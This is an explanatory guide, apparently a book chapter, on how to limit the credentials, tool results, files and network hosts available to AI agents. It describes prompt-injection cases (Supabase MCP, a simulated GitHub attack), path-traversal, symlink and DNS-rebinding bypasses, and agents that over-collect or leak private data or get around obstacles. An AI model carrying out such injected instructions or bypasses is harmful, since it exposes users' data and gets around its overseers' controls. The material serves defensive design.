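An owner who learns that a credential has been stolen wants it to stop working at once. Whether it can depends on how the receiving service checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a proposed internet standard, describes two designs. In one, the access token is only a reference, and the receiving service checks it with the issuer at every request, so the issuer can cancel it between requests. In the other, a self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature, so the receiving service can check it without contacting the issuer. This saves a call, but if the owner cancels the refresh token, the current access token may keep working until it expires. A cancellation can also reach some servers later than others.

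ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra's access tokens are self-contained, so the service that receives one normally checks it without contacting Entra. Microsoft tried shortening the tokens' lifetimes and found that this made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. Its newer system, continuous access evaluation, notifies services such as Exchange and Teams when, for example, an administrator disables an account, and they then reject that user's tokens. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day unless the administrator also revokes the user's sessions.

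Microsoft lets tokens under this system last up to 28 hours because events, rather than expiry, are supposed to end them. That long lifetime is reasonable only if the service receives those events. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes an extension of this system to the identities that applications use, which matters for an agent with its own identity. When an administrator marks the identity as compromised, Entra revokes its access, provided that its tokens support the system. Microsoft's own applications support it, but the article leaves open whether other developers will follow.

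According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials once STS has issued them, but AWS evaluates their permissions at every request. The owner can therefore remove all of a credential's permissions while it remains valid. *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this for a whole role by adding a rule that denies every action to any session that began before a cutoff. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to give the rule time to spread. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that policy changes in general can take a few minutes to take effect.

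The button interrupts every current session of the role, including legitimate ones, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. An owner can instead deny one session by name, which is a good reason for the host to name each session after its ticket. The button doesn't affect sessions that begin after the cutoff, so it stops a thief who copied a credential but not a hijacked agent whose host automatically fetches a new one. To stop the agent, the owner has to stop the renewals or change the role.

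### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts, which contain sales and support records. In August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used stolen tokens to copy those records, without needing to trick the chatbot. Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's finding that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform.

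Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700 and said that the thieves automated the work with a Python program. On 9 August the thieves also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August, according to Field Effect, twelve days after the first thefts. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not mention the stolen tokens.

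A one-hour access token copied on 8 August would have expired the same day. But ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists refresh tokens among the stolen credentials, and a thief who can use a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until someone cancels it. Short-lived access tokens alone might therefore not have ended the thefts. They would have ended if the whole connection had expired after a set time unless each customer approved it again.

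The thieves also looked for more credentials, including AWS access keys and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Revoking Drift's tokens doesn't disable an AWS key that someone pasted into a support case, so Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

Silverlock proposes binding each token to a second secret that stays on the host, so that a copied token is useless by itself. This stops a thief who finds a token in a log file, but not one who controls the host and can use both the token and the secret.

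Expiry protects even less against damage the agent itself causes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a 15-minute credential lasts a hundred times as long. An agent that reads an injected instruction can also act on it immediately, before its credential expires. Parkinson and colleagues conclude the same about disclosures, which can happen in seconds. They would forbid any action whose misuse is irreversible, or require approval each time.

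### Charging for access by the minute

Elastic least privilege, the scheme from Parkinson and colleagues, charges an agent by the minute for the power it holds and also limits how long each permission lasts. Each agent has a free baseline and an envelope, which is the most it may borrow without its owner changing the policy. A ceiling above both rules out the combination in Meta's Rule of Two and, in the example below, all deletions and administrative changes.

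The agent borrows permissions on leases, and stronger permissions have shorter ones. With the example's settings, a lease lasts at most 60/w minutes, where w is the weight of the permission. That allows 60 minutes for reading (weight 1) and 20 for writing (weight 3). The agent can return a permission early to stop paying for it. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. The cost per minute is

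ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term for each borrowed permission. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The factor h starts at 1 and makes bursts of requests expensive: every earlier request adds 0.25 to the h of a new one, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute.

In the worked example, a coding agent serves a user who maintains public repository A, contributes to public repository D and owns 48 private repositories. The agent's baseline lets it read the issues on A and D. Its envelope lets it open pull requests and read and write code in all 50 repositories.

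At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. It borrows read access for 1.5 units a minute and takes six minutes to find the fault. At minute 46 it adds write access. The two permissions would normally cost 12 units a minute, but the earlier request raises the rate to 14. Six minutes later the agent has delivered the fix and returns both. The total is

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units,

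with six minutes of write access. If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start for 20 minutes, it would have spent 20 × 12 = 240 units and held write access for the whole 20 minutes.

The budget was large enough for either plan. Even the plan that used more units would have reduced it by only 140 after refills, so the scheme doesn't force the agent to be frugal. Earlier schemes of this kind were for human employees and relied on their wish to avoid an audit. An agent has no such wish, although it may save units if it can work out that an empty budget would stop its task.

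The second example follows the simulated GitHub attack minute by minute. At minute 90, in a new session, the agent starts summarising the issues in D and reads the planted instruction. From minute 92, it asks for read access to one private repository a minute. The first uses 3.5 units a minute, and by the eighth, at minute 99, the total rate is 49.3. A request at minute 96 to open a pull request on D fails because it would complete the forbidden combination.

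At minute 100 the agent requests a ninth repository. The issuer grants a request only if the remaining budget would last ten minutes at the new rate. That would take almost 590 units, and only about 450 are left, so the issuer refers the request to the owner and adds the next 21 requests to it. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories, made while the agent was summarizing public issues, instead of 22 separate prompts. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories. The agent has had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, although the leases were for 60.

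At minute 125 the agent tries the pull request again. It can no longer open any private repository, but its context still contains what it read earlier. The issuer refuses because the context session hasn't ended. A system that checked only current credentials would have found no private access and allowed the pull request.

The budget limits exposure, measured as the weight of each borrowed permission multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Over any period, total exposure cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra units the owner approves. Starting from a full budget, the limit for an hour is 600 + 60 × 5 = 900, before any extra units. In a session that combines untrusted text with private data, s is 3 and the limit falls to 300, enough to read five private repositories for the whole hour.

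The bound holds only if every credential comes from the issuer. It doesn't cover a forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS. Slow revocation also weakens it. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, but a write lease lasts only 20 minutes, so the issuer would have to revoke the token early or put a gateway in front of GitHub. An attacker who can't steal anything may still make the agent use up its budget, which stops legitimate work.

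These numbers only illustrate an untested proposal. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing whether real models respond to prices by comparing agents that see no prices, agents with a written instruction to prefer less access, and agents that see prices with and without an enforced budget. If behaviour changes only when the budget is enforced, showing prices to the model adds little.

### When a task outlasts its credential

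Short-lived credentials were interrupting build automation before agents used them. Jenkins' *GitHub app token expires after 1 hours*, a bug report that has since been resolved with a fix, describes a scan of an organisation's repositories that needed more than an hour. When its token expired, the scan continued anonymously with a limit of 60 requests an hour and could not finish, so an operator would have seen a slow job rather than an access error.

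GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* records a related fault. Jobs with a time limit of more than an hour failed to upload their files because they requested a longer session than the one hour AWS allows for credentials obtained through another role. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* recommends avoiding that limit by letting the machine that runs the job assume the role directly, for up to 12 hours. Long jobs can then finish, but a stolen credential may work for 12 hours instead of one.

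The right length of access is harder to guess for an agent, because the same request may take three tool calls or three hundred. A builder should measure how long the agent's own runs take, including the slow ones, rather than rely on how long a person would need for the same task. The measurement should include time spent waiting. If the support agent asks staff to approve a refund of more than $50, its credential may expire before anyone replies.

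Expiry does the most harm when it falls between two steps that must both be completed. Suppose the shop now lets the agent handle exchanges, and a customer wants to exchange her kettle for one in a different colour. The agent refunds the first order, but then its credential expires and the replacement order fails. If the agent stops there, the customer has her money but no kettle, and if it starts over, it may refund her twice.

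Making the refund operation idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, prevents the second refund. The host attaches a unique identifier built from the ticket and order numbers. If the payment service receives the same identifier again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. The host can then retry a request when it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded.

Checkpoints solve the problem of the missing kettle by letting an interrupted job resume. After every step, the host records what the agent has completed, outside the model's context. Once the host has a new credential, it checks that nobody has changed the order in the meantime and continues from the last completed step. The host can also restart the agent with an empty context and give it only the list of remaining steps, so that customers' data doesn't build up in the context during a long job.

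The host still has to decide how often to renew access. In Silverlock's model, each renewal repeats the check on what the task may do, and it can't restore access that the task has lost or extend the task's maximum lifetime. The shop could renew every 15 minutes while a ticket is open, for up to two hours in total. The host should read the ticket's status from the ticketing system, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that the ticket was still open and keep its access for the full two hours. The host should also renew before a step that might outlast the current credential, and issue the refund credential only after staff approve the payment.

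Some operations, such as a three-hour database conversion, can't stop halfway. For that conversion, a four-hour credential that works only on that database is safer than a broad role that the host renews every hour indefinitely.

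## How much of a tool's result should the agent see?

Result filtering means removing or reducing data in a tool's output before the model sees it. Credentials and time limits can't control what happens to a result once it is in the agent's context. The model may repeat it in a later email or tool call, and the result may contain an injected instruction. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which needs protection from unauthorised reading and is also full of text from strangers.

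Suppose a customer asks the shop's support agent when her kettle will arrive. Under the broad design, the order lookup returns her whole record, including her home address, phone number, past orders, staff notes and the delivery note she typed at checkout. Under the narrow design, it returns only the item, the price and the delivery status, which is still enough to answer her question.

With the whole record in context, though, someone who has broken into her mailbox can get her address by asking where the parcel is going. The agent might also copy a staff note about suspected fraud into its reply. The delivery note is free text, so anyone who places an order can hide an instruction in it. The three fields in the narrow result come from the shop's own systems, and customers can't write in them.

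### Five places to cut a result

The shop can reduce a result at several points between the database and the model. The table lists the methods roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Method | Where it runs | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Row and column rules** | In the database | Fixed rules for each role |
| **Field selection** | In the tool | Fixed code if the builder set the list; the model if it can request any field |
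| **Size caps** | In the tool or the host | Fixed code |
| **Removal of secrets and personal data** | In the host or a gateway, after the tool responds | Fixed patterns or a second model |
| **Typed values only** | Between the tool and the model that chooses actions | Fixed code checks each value; a second model often extracts it |

Row-level security is a database feature that attaches a condition to a table, so that each role gets only the rows that meet it. For the shop's order lookup, the condition is that the order belongs to the ticket's customer. Column rules limit which fields each role can read. The database applies both to every query, including one written by a hijacked agent, so they are the hardest of these limits to bypass by manipulating the agent. But they don't apply if the agent connects under an exempt role.

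### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 a team called General Analysis showed how an agent could leak the contents of a database hosted by Supabase, which provides databases for application developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the team's scenario, in which a developer asks Cursor, connected to Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest support tickets.

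*When AI Has Root*, a blog post by the security vendor Pomerium, describes three roles with access to the database. Customers used a public form that let them create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected as "service_role", which bypasses all row-level security by design and can run any query on any table.

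The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked about the latest tickets, the agent read this one, opened a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and copied its contents into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. A support worker fooled by the same ticket could not have opened the table.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that there was no reported case of a customer losing data this way. It also denied that the server bypasses row-level security, but conceded that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database enforced its rules, which exempted the agent's role.

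Supabase had already tried filtering. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and it experimented with models that classify dangerous content. Supabase said this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data. A developer testing an application can follow that advice, but the shop's support agent can't, because it has to look up real orders, so it needs a database role that is subject to the row-level access rules.

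Supabase also offers a read-only option for the server. In the demonstration, that would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but the agent could still have read them. A read-only GitHub token has the same limitation.

### Choosing fields

A tool can return a fixed list of fields or let the agent request the ones it wants. Agents that can choose often request more data than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with invented records and no attacker. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory values from a patient's file. It could request those two fields, or enter an asterisk and get the entire record, including the patient's national identity number and home address.

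Asking for too many fields was one of seven kinds of excess in the test. Others included opening unrelated files and loading a patient's full history when the task concerned only today. Across all seven, the share of cases in which agents took private data the task didn't need ranged from 6.77% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take more unneeded data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with the second-highest completion rate but excess data in only 20.56% of cases. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so current models may behave differently.

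After each task, the researchers turned off the agent's tools and asked a question designed to draw out the private information. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in about 88% of the cases where it had taken more data than the task required. This was a stress test, and real users may seldom ask such questions, but the result shows how easily an agent can be led to disclose data in its context.

Telling the agent in the system prompt to take less only partly helped. The rate of excess fell from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1. A builder who knows which fields a job needs should therefore write the tool's code to return only those fields. The agent then can't answer a question the builder didn't foresee, such as whether the kettle is still under warranty. A second narrow tool for warranties would let it answer that question without exposing the whole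 record.

An agent can also leak excess data while doing an ordinary task. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file-reading tool returned the full transaction record, and the agent sent the auditor the credit card number and security code too. In a test environment built from 6,675 real tools, the researchers found such over-sharing in 57.07% of the possible chains of tool calls. They wrote prompts to trigger each chain, and a panel of language models judged which data was necessary, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. It still suggests that tools that return everything are common.

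A size cap is a cruder control that limits each result to, say, 50 rows or 10,000 characters, whatever they contain. It stops a single overly broad query from pulling the whole customer table into the context, but it doesn't reliably block injected instructions, which can fit in one sentence. An agent can also repeat the query to get more rows, so the host should cap the total for the session as well as each result.

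### Removing secrets and personal data

Field selection works poorly on text such as logs and configuration files, where a password may sit on the line below a harmless setting. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a coding agent that exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. It had read an entire configuration file in ten sessions over three weeks. The article also describes a routine code review in which an agent couldn't find its configuration file and instead read all of the computer's environment variables (the settings that programs inherit when they start), including live passwords.

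TechRadar's tags for the article name the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so the story probably comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem. The agent's "confession" in the headline is also weak evidence, for the same reason as the one at PocketOS. But the mechanism is plausible, because a file-reading tool normally returns the whole file even if the agent needs only one line.

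The usual defence is a scanner that replaces secrets before the result reaches the model. Most scanners are fixed code that looks for patterns, such as the prefix a provider puts on its keys or a long random string. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports on a study by Apiiro, another security vendor, of public copies of a file in which Claude Code stores commands that the developer has permanently approved. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of 103,617 repositories (about 2%). Two widely used scanners missed most passwords typed into database commands, because such a password can look like any other word. These secrets leaked through saved commands rather than tool results, but a scanner would have to recognise the same text in either place.

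Personal data is harder still to filter, since a fact can be sensitive without looking like it. *ToolMinimize* (Li, 2026) gives the example of "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a cancer hospital whose name implies a diagnosis. A pattern that matches phone numbers and addresses won't catch it. A second model might, but it can make mistakes too.

For configuration files, the host can avoid most of this guesswork by returning the name of every setting and masking every value except those on a list of harmless ones. The agent then learns that a database password exists. If it needs to run a command that uses the password, the host inserts the real value outside the agent's context.

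### Passing on only typed values

Under the strictest method, the model that chooses actions never reads text written by strangers. It receives only values of a fixed type, such as a date, an amount, an eight-digit order number or one item from a short list. For example, when a customer writes to a shop, a second model with no tools reads the message and fills in a form with the order number and one of four categories: refund, exchange, delivery or other. Ordinary code rejects anything that doesn't fit the form.

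An injected instruction can still make the second model choose "refund" when the customer asked about delivery. But it can't tell the main agent to email a hundred customer records, because the form has no field that could hold that instruction. The protection disappears if the builder adds a free-text field, such as "summary".

CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, uses a privileged model to plan the work and a separate, quarantined model to handle untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan and enforces policies on where data may go. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests a lighter design that extracts the data the agent needs from each tool result and checks for text that would trigger another tool. The two steps can run in either order.

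Typed values leave out detail. If a customer writes that the kettle arrived intact but smells of burning plastic, the message fits under "refund" or "other", and the agent wouldn't learn from either value that the product may be dangerous. The shop would have to send messages marked "other" to staff.

### What filtering does to attacks and to finished work

Most experiments on filtering use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, with attacks planted in the tool results. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used it in *Indirect Prompt Injections* to test two filters, both language models. The minimiser removes private data from what the agent sends to a tool. The sanitiser reads each result alongside the user's task and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

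| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimiser | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitiser | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0.00% |

The CaMeL figures come from the system's developers, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them. They also found faults in the benchmark. Some of its planted attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the items on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker.

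The detector did the most harm to ordinary work. It is a classifier that ends the whole run when it flags a result, so one false alarm makes the task fail. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations much like the shop's, the agent completed 51.73% of tasks with no defence and 6.90% with a detector. It completed 59.09% with the sanitiser, which cuts out a suspicious passage and lets the agent continue. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared defences on 76 tasks and found a similar problem. A classifier reduced successful attacks to 7.9%, but task success fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. When a model picked the relevant tools before the agent started, successful attacks fell to 6.5% with no loss of task success, which suggests that a builder should limit the tools before adding a classifier.

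*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes data minimisation as part of a larger design called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. A minimiser model gives the temporary agent only the personal data the task requires. A firewall with fixed rules converts outside content into a predefined format, and another filter checks the temporary agent's answer before it reaches the persistent agent.

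On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate across the four groups of tasks from 44.35% to 4.34%. (The paper's text gives the undefended rate as 58.84%, but its table lists that figure as the average rate of task completion under attack.) Task success without attacks barely changed, from 83.81% to 82.00%. The result is promising, but the main comparison used one type of attack. It also switched on all the components together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from minimising data.

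GPT-4o's age doesn't fully explain the high attack rates. *AgentSentry* (2026) found that Qwen3-Max, a later model, completed 85.57% of AgentDojo tasks when it wasn't under attack, but that one family of attacks succeeded against it 60.71% of the time.

### Missed attacks and missing content

The sanitiser's perfect score came from attacks written without any knowledge of it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked it in three stages on the Slack tasks. The standard attacks all failed. Instructions disguised as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. For the rest, another model rewrote the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence, which raised the total to 30%. The comparable figure for PromptArmor, an earlier filter that also uses a model, was 75.5%. The sanitiser is the better filter, but the shop would still need its limits on refunds and email.

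Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. In tests without an attack, the agent completed nine AgentDojo tasks less reliably when the sanitiser was on. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute seven of these cases to the agent's own mistakes and two to the sanitiser, which had cut necessary content. The problem may be worse for a support agent, because customers' messages are full of legitimate instructions. A filter that removes instructions from strangers would delete "Please cancel the second kettle and refund it", which is the request the agent needs to act on.

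The sanitiser produces an explanation of what it removed, but the agent receives only the cleaned text, so it can't tell a complete result from a partial one. Size caps cause the same problem. Suppose a café that buys from the shop asks how much it has spent this year. It has placed 130 orders, but the lookup returns only 50, without a warning. The agent adds up those 50 and reports the sum as the year's total. Every call has succeeded, so the logs show no error, and the café may put the wrong figure in its accounts. Silent truncation like this is more dangerous than a refusal because nobody has a reason to check the answer.

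The remedy is for the tool to state what it has left out. For the café, the result could begin:

```
orders_returned: 50
orders_matching: 130
next_page: available
fields_withheld: home_address, card_number
to_request_withheld_fields: ask support staff
```

The agent can now fetch the remaining pages or tell the café that the total covers only 50 orders. The same principle applies when a tool fails. In the PrivacyPeek tests, a missing or unreadable file produced an explicit error instead of substitute content.

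Fixed code should write the notice that data is missing and keep it separate from any free text in the result. Otherwise a stranger could put a fake notice in a ticket, telling the agent to email an outside address for the remaining orders. The notice should also state who can supply the missing data, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for its own way around it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

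A notice that a field has been withheld can itself reveal too much. If the lookup's result lists "fraud_investigation" as withheld, the agent may tell the customer that the shop is investigating her. The builder should leave such a field out of the tool's description so the agent never learns that it exists.

Labeling private data as confidential does not protect it as well as removing it. Some of the PrivacyPeek records contained a confidentiality warning next to the private information. When questioned, five of the ten agents disclosed the information at least three percentage points more often in these cases than in the others, and only three disclosed it at least three points less often.

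## Which files and which internet addresses should the agent reach?

An agent can reach much without a credential from its host. An agent with a shell, a tool that runs any command, can open every file that its user account can open. The agent at PocketOS found its token this way, and nothing then stopped it from contacting Railway. Path and domain limits restrict the machine the agent works on. A path allow-list names the files and directories the agent may read or write, and the system refuses all others. A domain allow-list does the same for internet hosts.

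The shop's narrow design has one of each, with two folders on the first list and three hosts on the second.

### Finding the real path

Suppose the shop's refund rules are in `/shop/rules` and the card records are in `/shop/customers`. When the agent asks for a file, the host should first find the file's real path, meaning its actual location on the disk. It should then compare that path with the list, folder by folder, and check whether the matching entry allows the operation, since permission to read doesn't include permission to write.

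A quicker check would use only the text of the request and accept anything that begins with `/shop/rules`. The table shows how this check fails.

| Requested path | Where it leads | Text comparison | Real-path comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/shop/rules/refunds.txt` | The same place | Allowed | Allowed |
| `/shop/rules-old/salaries.csv` | The same place | Allowed | Refused |
| `/shop/rules/../customers/cards.csv` | `/shop/customers/cards.csv` | Allowed | Refused |
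| `/shop/rules/latest.txt`, a link | `/shop/customers/cards.csv` | Allowed | Refused |

The salaries file gets through because "rules-old" begins with "rules". Adding a slash to the end of the list entry would block that request, but the card records would still be exposed. Two dots in a path mean the parent folder, so the third request enters `/shop/rules` and immediately leaves it. The last request uses a symbolic link, a file that only points to another location. A stranger could hide such a link in an archive that someone unpacks into the folder.

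Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account of the limits on the company's own agents, warns that software has to resolve links before it checks a path, or a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. The warning comes from work on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office tasks. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the company's coding agent, Codex, also guards against mistakes in the list itself by rejecting an entry that uses two dots to get out of the workspace, the project folder the agent is working in.

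A file that the agent is about to create has no real path yet, so the host has to resolve the folder that will hold it. The check can also fail if another program swaps the file for a link after the host has checked it, because the host then approves one file and opens another. The operating system can avoid this because it applies its limit as it opens the file.

### Reading, writing and code that runs later

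Codex marks each path as read, write or deny. Write access includes reading, renaming and deleting. A rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, and if two rules name the same path, deny overrides write, and write overrides read. A user can therefore deny access to her Documents folder but allow it for one project inside, or allow access to the project but deny it for the files that hold its passwords.

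She may not know where all those files are, so Codex also accepts patterns such as "every file ending in .env". On Linux, it looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, and she may have to set how many folders deep it searches. If the number is too small, a password file in a deeper folder can remain readable.

An agent with write access can destroy data. Cowork has a setting that lets an agent change files but not delete them. This prevents some accidents, but the agent can still overwrite a good file with a bad one.

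A less obvious danger is that the agent writes something that runs later. A shell startup file runs each time the user opens a terminal, and a hook in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can run when she saves her work. A hijacked agent that can write to either can leave commands there that will run with the user's full access. Claude Code and Codex both keep certain paths read-only, even inside a folder the agent may otherwise change. These paths include the agents' own settings, because an agent that could edit them could add entries to its own allow-list.

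This protection can't cover everything. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps in the project may also run later outside the sandbox. Changing those files is often the job the user assigned, so she has to read the changes before she runs them.

A settings file can also do harm if the software reads it too early. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a stranger's project run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and Claude Code loaded the project's settings, including a command to run at startup, before asking whether she trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for her answer before loading such settings.

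### Why a tool's own check isn't enough

Suppose the shop's file-reading tool checks every path correctly, and the builder then gives the agent a shell to produce weekly reports. The agent can now run a short Python program that opens the card records without using the file-reading tool, so the tool's check never runs.

The host can learn little about what a program will do by inspecting the command before running it. A command such as "run the tests" starts whatever code the project contains. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* contrasts permission rules, which the host applies before a command starts, with a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts the running process. The sandbox's limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

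On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a restricted view of the disk and, if required, no network. Any process that the command starts inherits the limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers (programs that download and install software) and test runners as examples of such processes.

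The sandbox restricts only what starts inside it, which in Claude Code means shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. Blocking a folder in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it. The University of Vermont's support page *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* therefore lists the two controls separately. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

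Exceptions also weaken the sandbox. Developers often need Docker, which runs programs in containers, but it doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. A user can run Docker commands outside the sandbox, where they have her full access. She can also let the sandbox reach the socket through which Docker receives commands, but Anthropic warns that this effectively grants access to the whole machine.

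### How a proxy checks an internet address

A domain allow-list usually works through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. For example, a sandboxed command might need to connect to the shop's payment provider.

1. The operating system blocks the command's direct route to the internet and leaves it a connection to the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy for the payment provider by name.
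3. The proxy compares the name with the allow-list and with any list of forbidden hosts, which takes priority.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name and refuses if it is a forbidden local address.
5. The proxy connects to the host and passes data in both directions.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a command inside can't rewrite its rules.

Looking up the address matters because a domain's owner decides which address its name leads to. A harmless-looking name could lead back to the user's machine or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which may give credentials to any program on that machine. By default, Claude Code and Codex both block names that resolve to such addresses. Codex also blocks names that lead to a company's private network, whereas Claude Code connects to them if they are on the list.

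The owner of a domain can try to get around the lookup by changing the address the domain resolves to between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls Codex's check "best-effort" for this reason. To prevent this completely, the software would have to connect to the exact address it checked.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can filter by host name but not by page, content or type of request. Claude Code's proxy also takes the host name from the command and doesn't verify it against the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one if both sit behind the same infrastructure.

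A proxy can inspect more of the traffic if it decrypts it and then encrypts it again. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's own certificate, and some will reject it. The proxy also handles every password and token in the traffic, so a fault in it becomes more serious. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials but doesn't inspect the content.

A proxy that can read requests can also restrict which types it allows. A web browser uses GET to fetch a page and POST to submit a form or upload a file. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode in Codex that permits only GET and two similar request types. This mode also turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't distinguish downloads from uploads when the data inside is encrypted. According to Silverlock, a network control can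 enforce a request type only if the protocol exposes it or a trusted component decrypts the traffic.

Limiting an agent to GET requests blocks ordinary uploads but not every leak. An agent could still ask a permitted host for a page whose name is a stolen password. An attacker who owns that host can find the password in its logs, but he normally can't see the logs of a host owned by a reputable company. The limit on request types therefore works best together with a short list of permitted hosts.

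### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The table below lists the defaults for agents on a user's own computer, according to the two companies' documentation. The Codex column is based on pages from May and July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox** | Off until the user turns it on | On in the default mode |
| **Files that shell commands can read** | The whole disk, apart from paths the user denies | More than the workspace, unless the user denies the rest of the disk |
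| **Files that shell commands can change** | The working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds | The workspace and temporary directories |
| **Internet access for shell commands** | No host on the list at first; a new host needs approval | Off |
| **If the system can't enforce the limits** | Runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has forbidden this | Refuses to run the command or rejects the policy |

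The first four entries for Claude Code, other than the sandbox being off, apply once the user has turned it on.

Codex has the safer default, since a user who changes nothing gets a sandbox and no network access. But turning on the network setting gives commands unrestricted access. The user has to add domain rules separately, and could easily assume the sandbox still restricts traffic. In Claude Code, the list of permitted hosts starts empty, and the user approves each new host for one session or permanently. In auto mode, a second model reviews the hosts instead. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, commands can reach any host not explicitly denied, unless a stricter setting locks the list.

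Claude Code and Codex both leave more files readable than a typical task requires. By default, Claude Code lets shell commands read `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh`, where developers keep their AWS keys and server login keys. It has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to block each file by name, or block her whole home directory and then allow the project directory. In Codex, she can block the whole disk and then allow the workspace and the system files that common programs need.

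The defaults differ again when the agent runs on the company's servers. In Codex's cloud version, the environment can use the internet during setup to install the software the project needs. It then removes any secrets the user configured, so an injected instruction can't use them, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has allowed internet access. A malicious package could still steal the secrets, because its installation script runs during setup, when the secrets and the network are both available.

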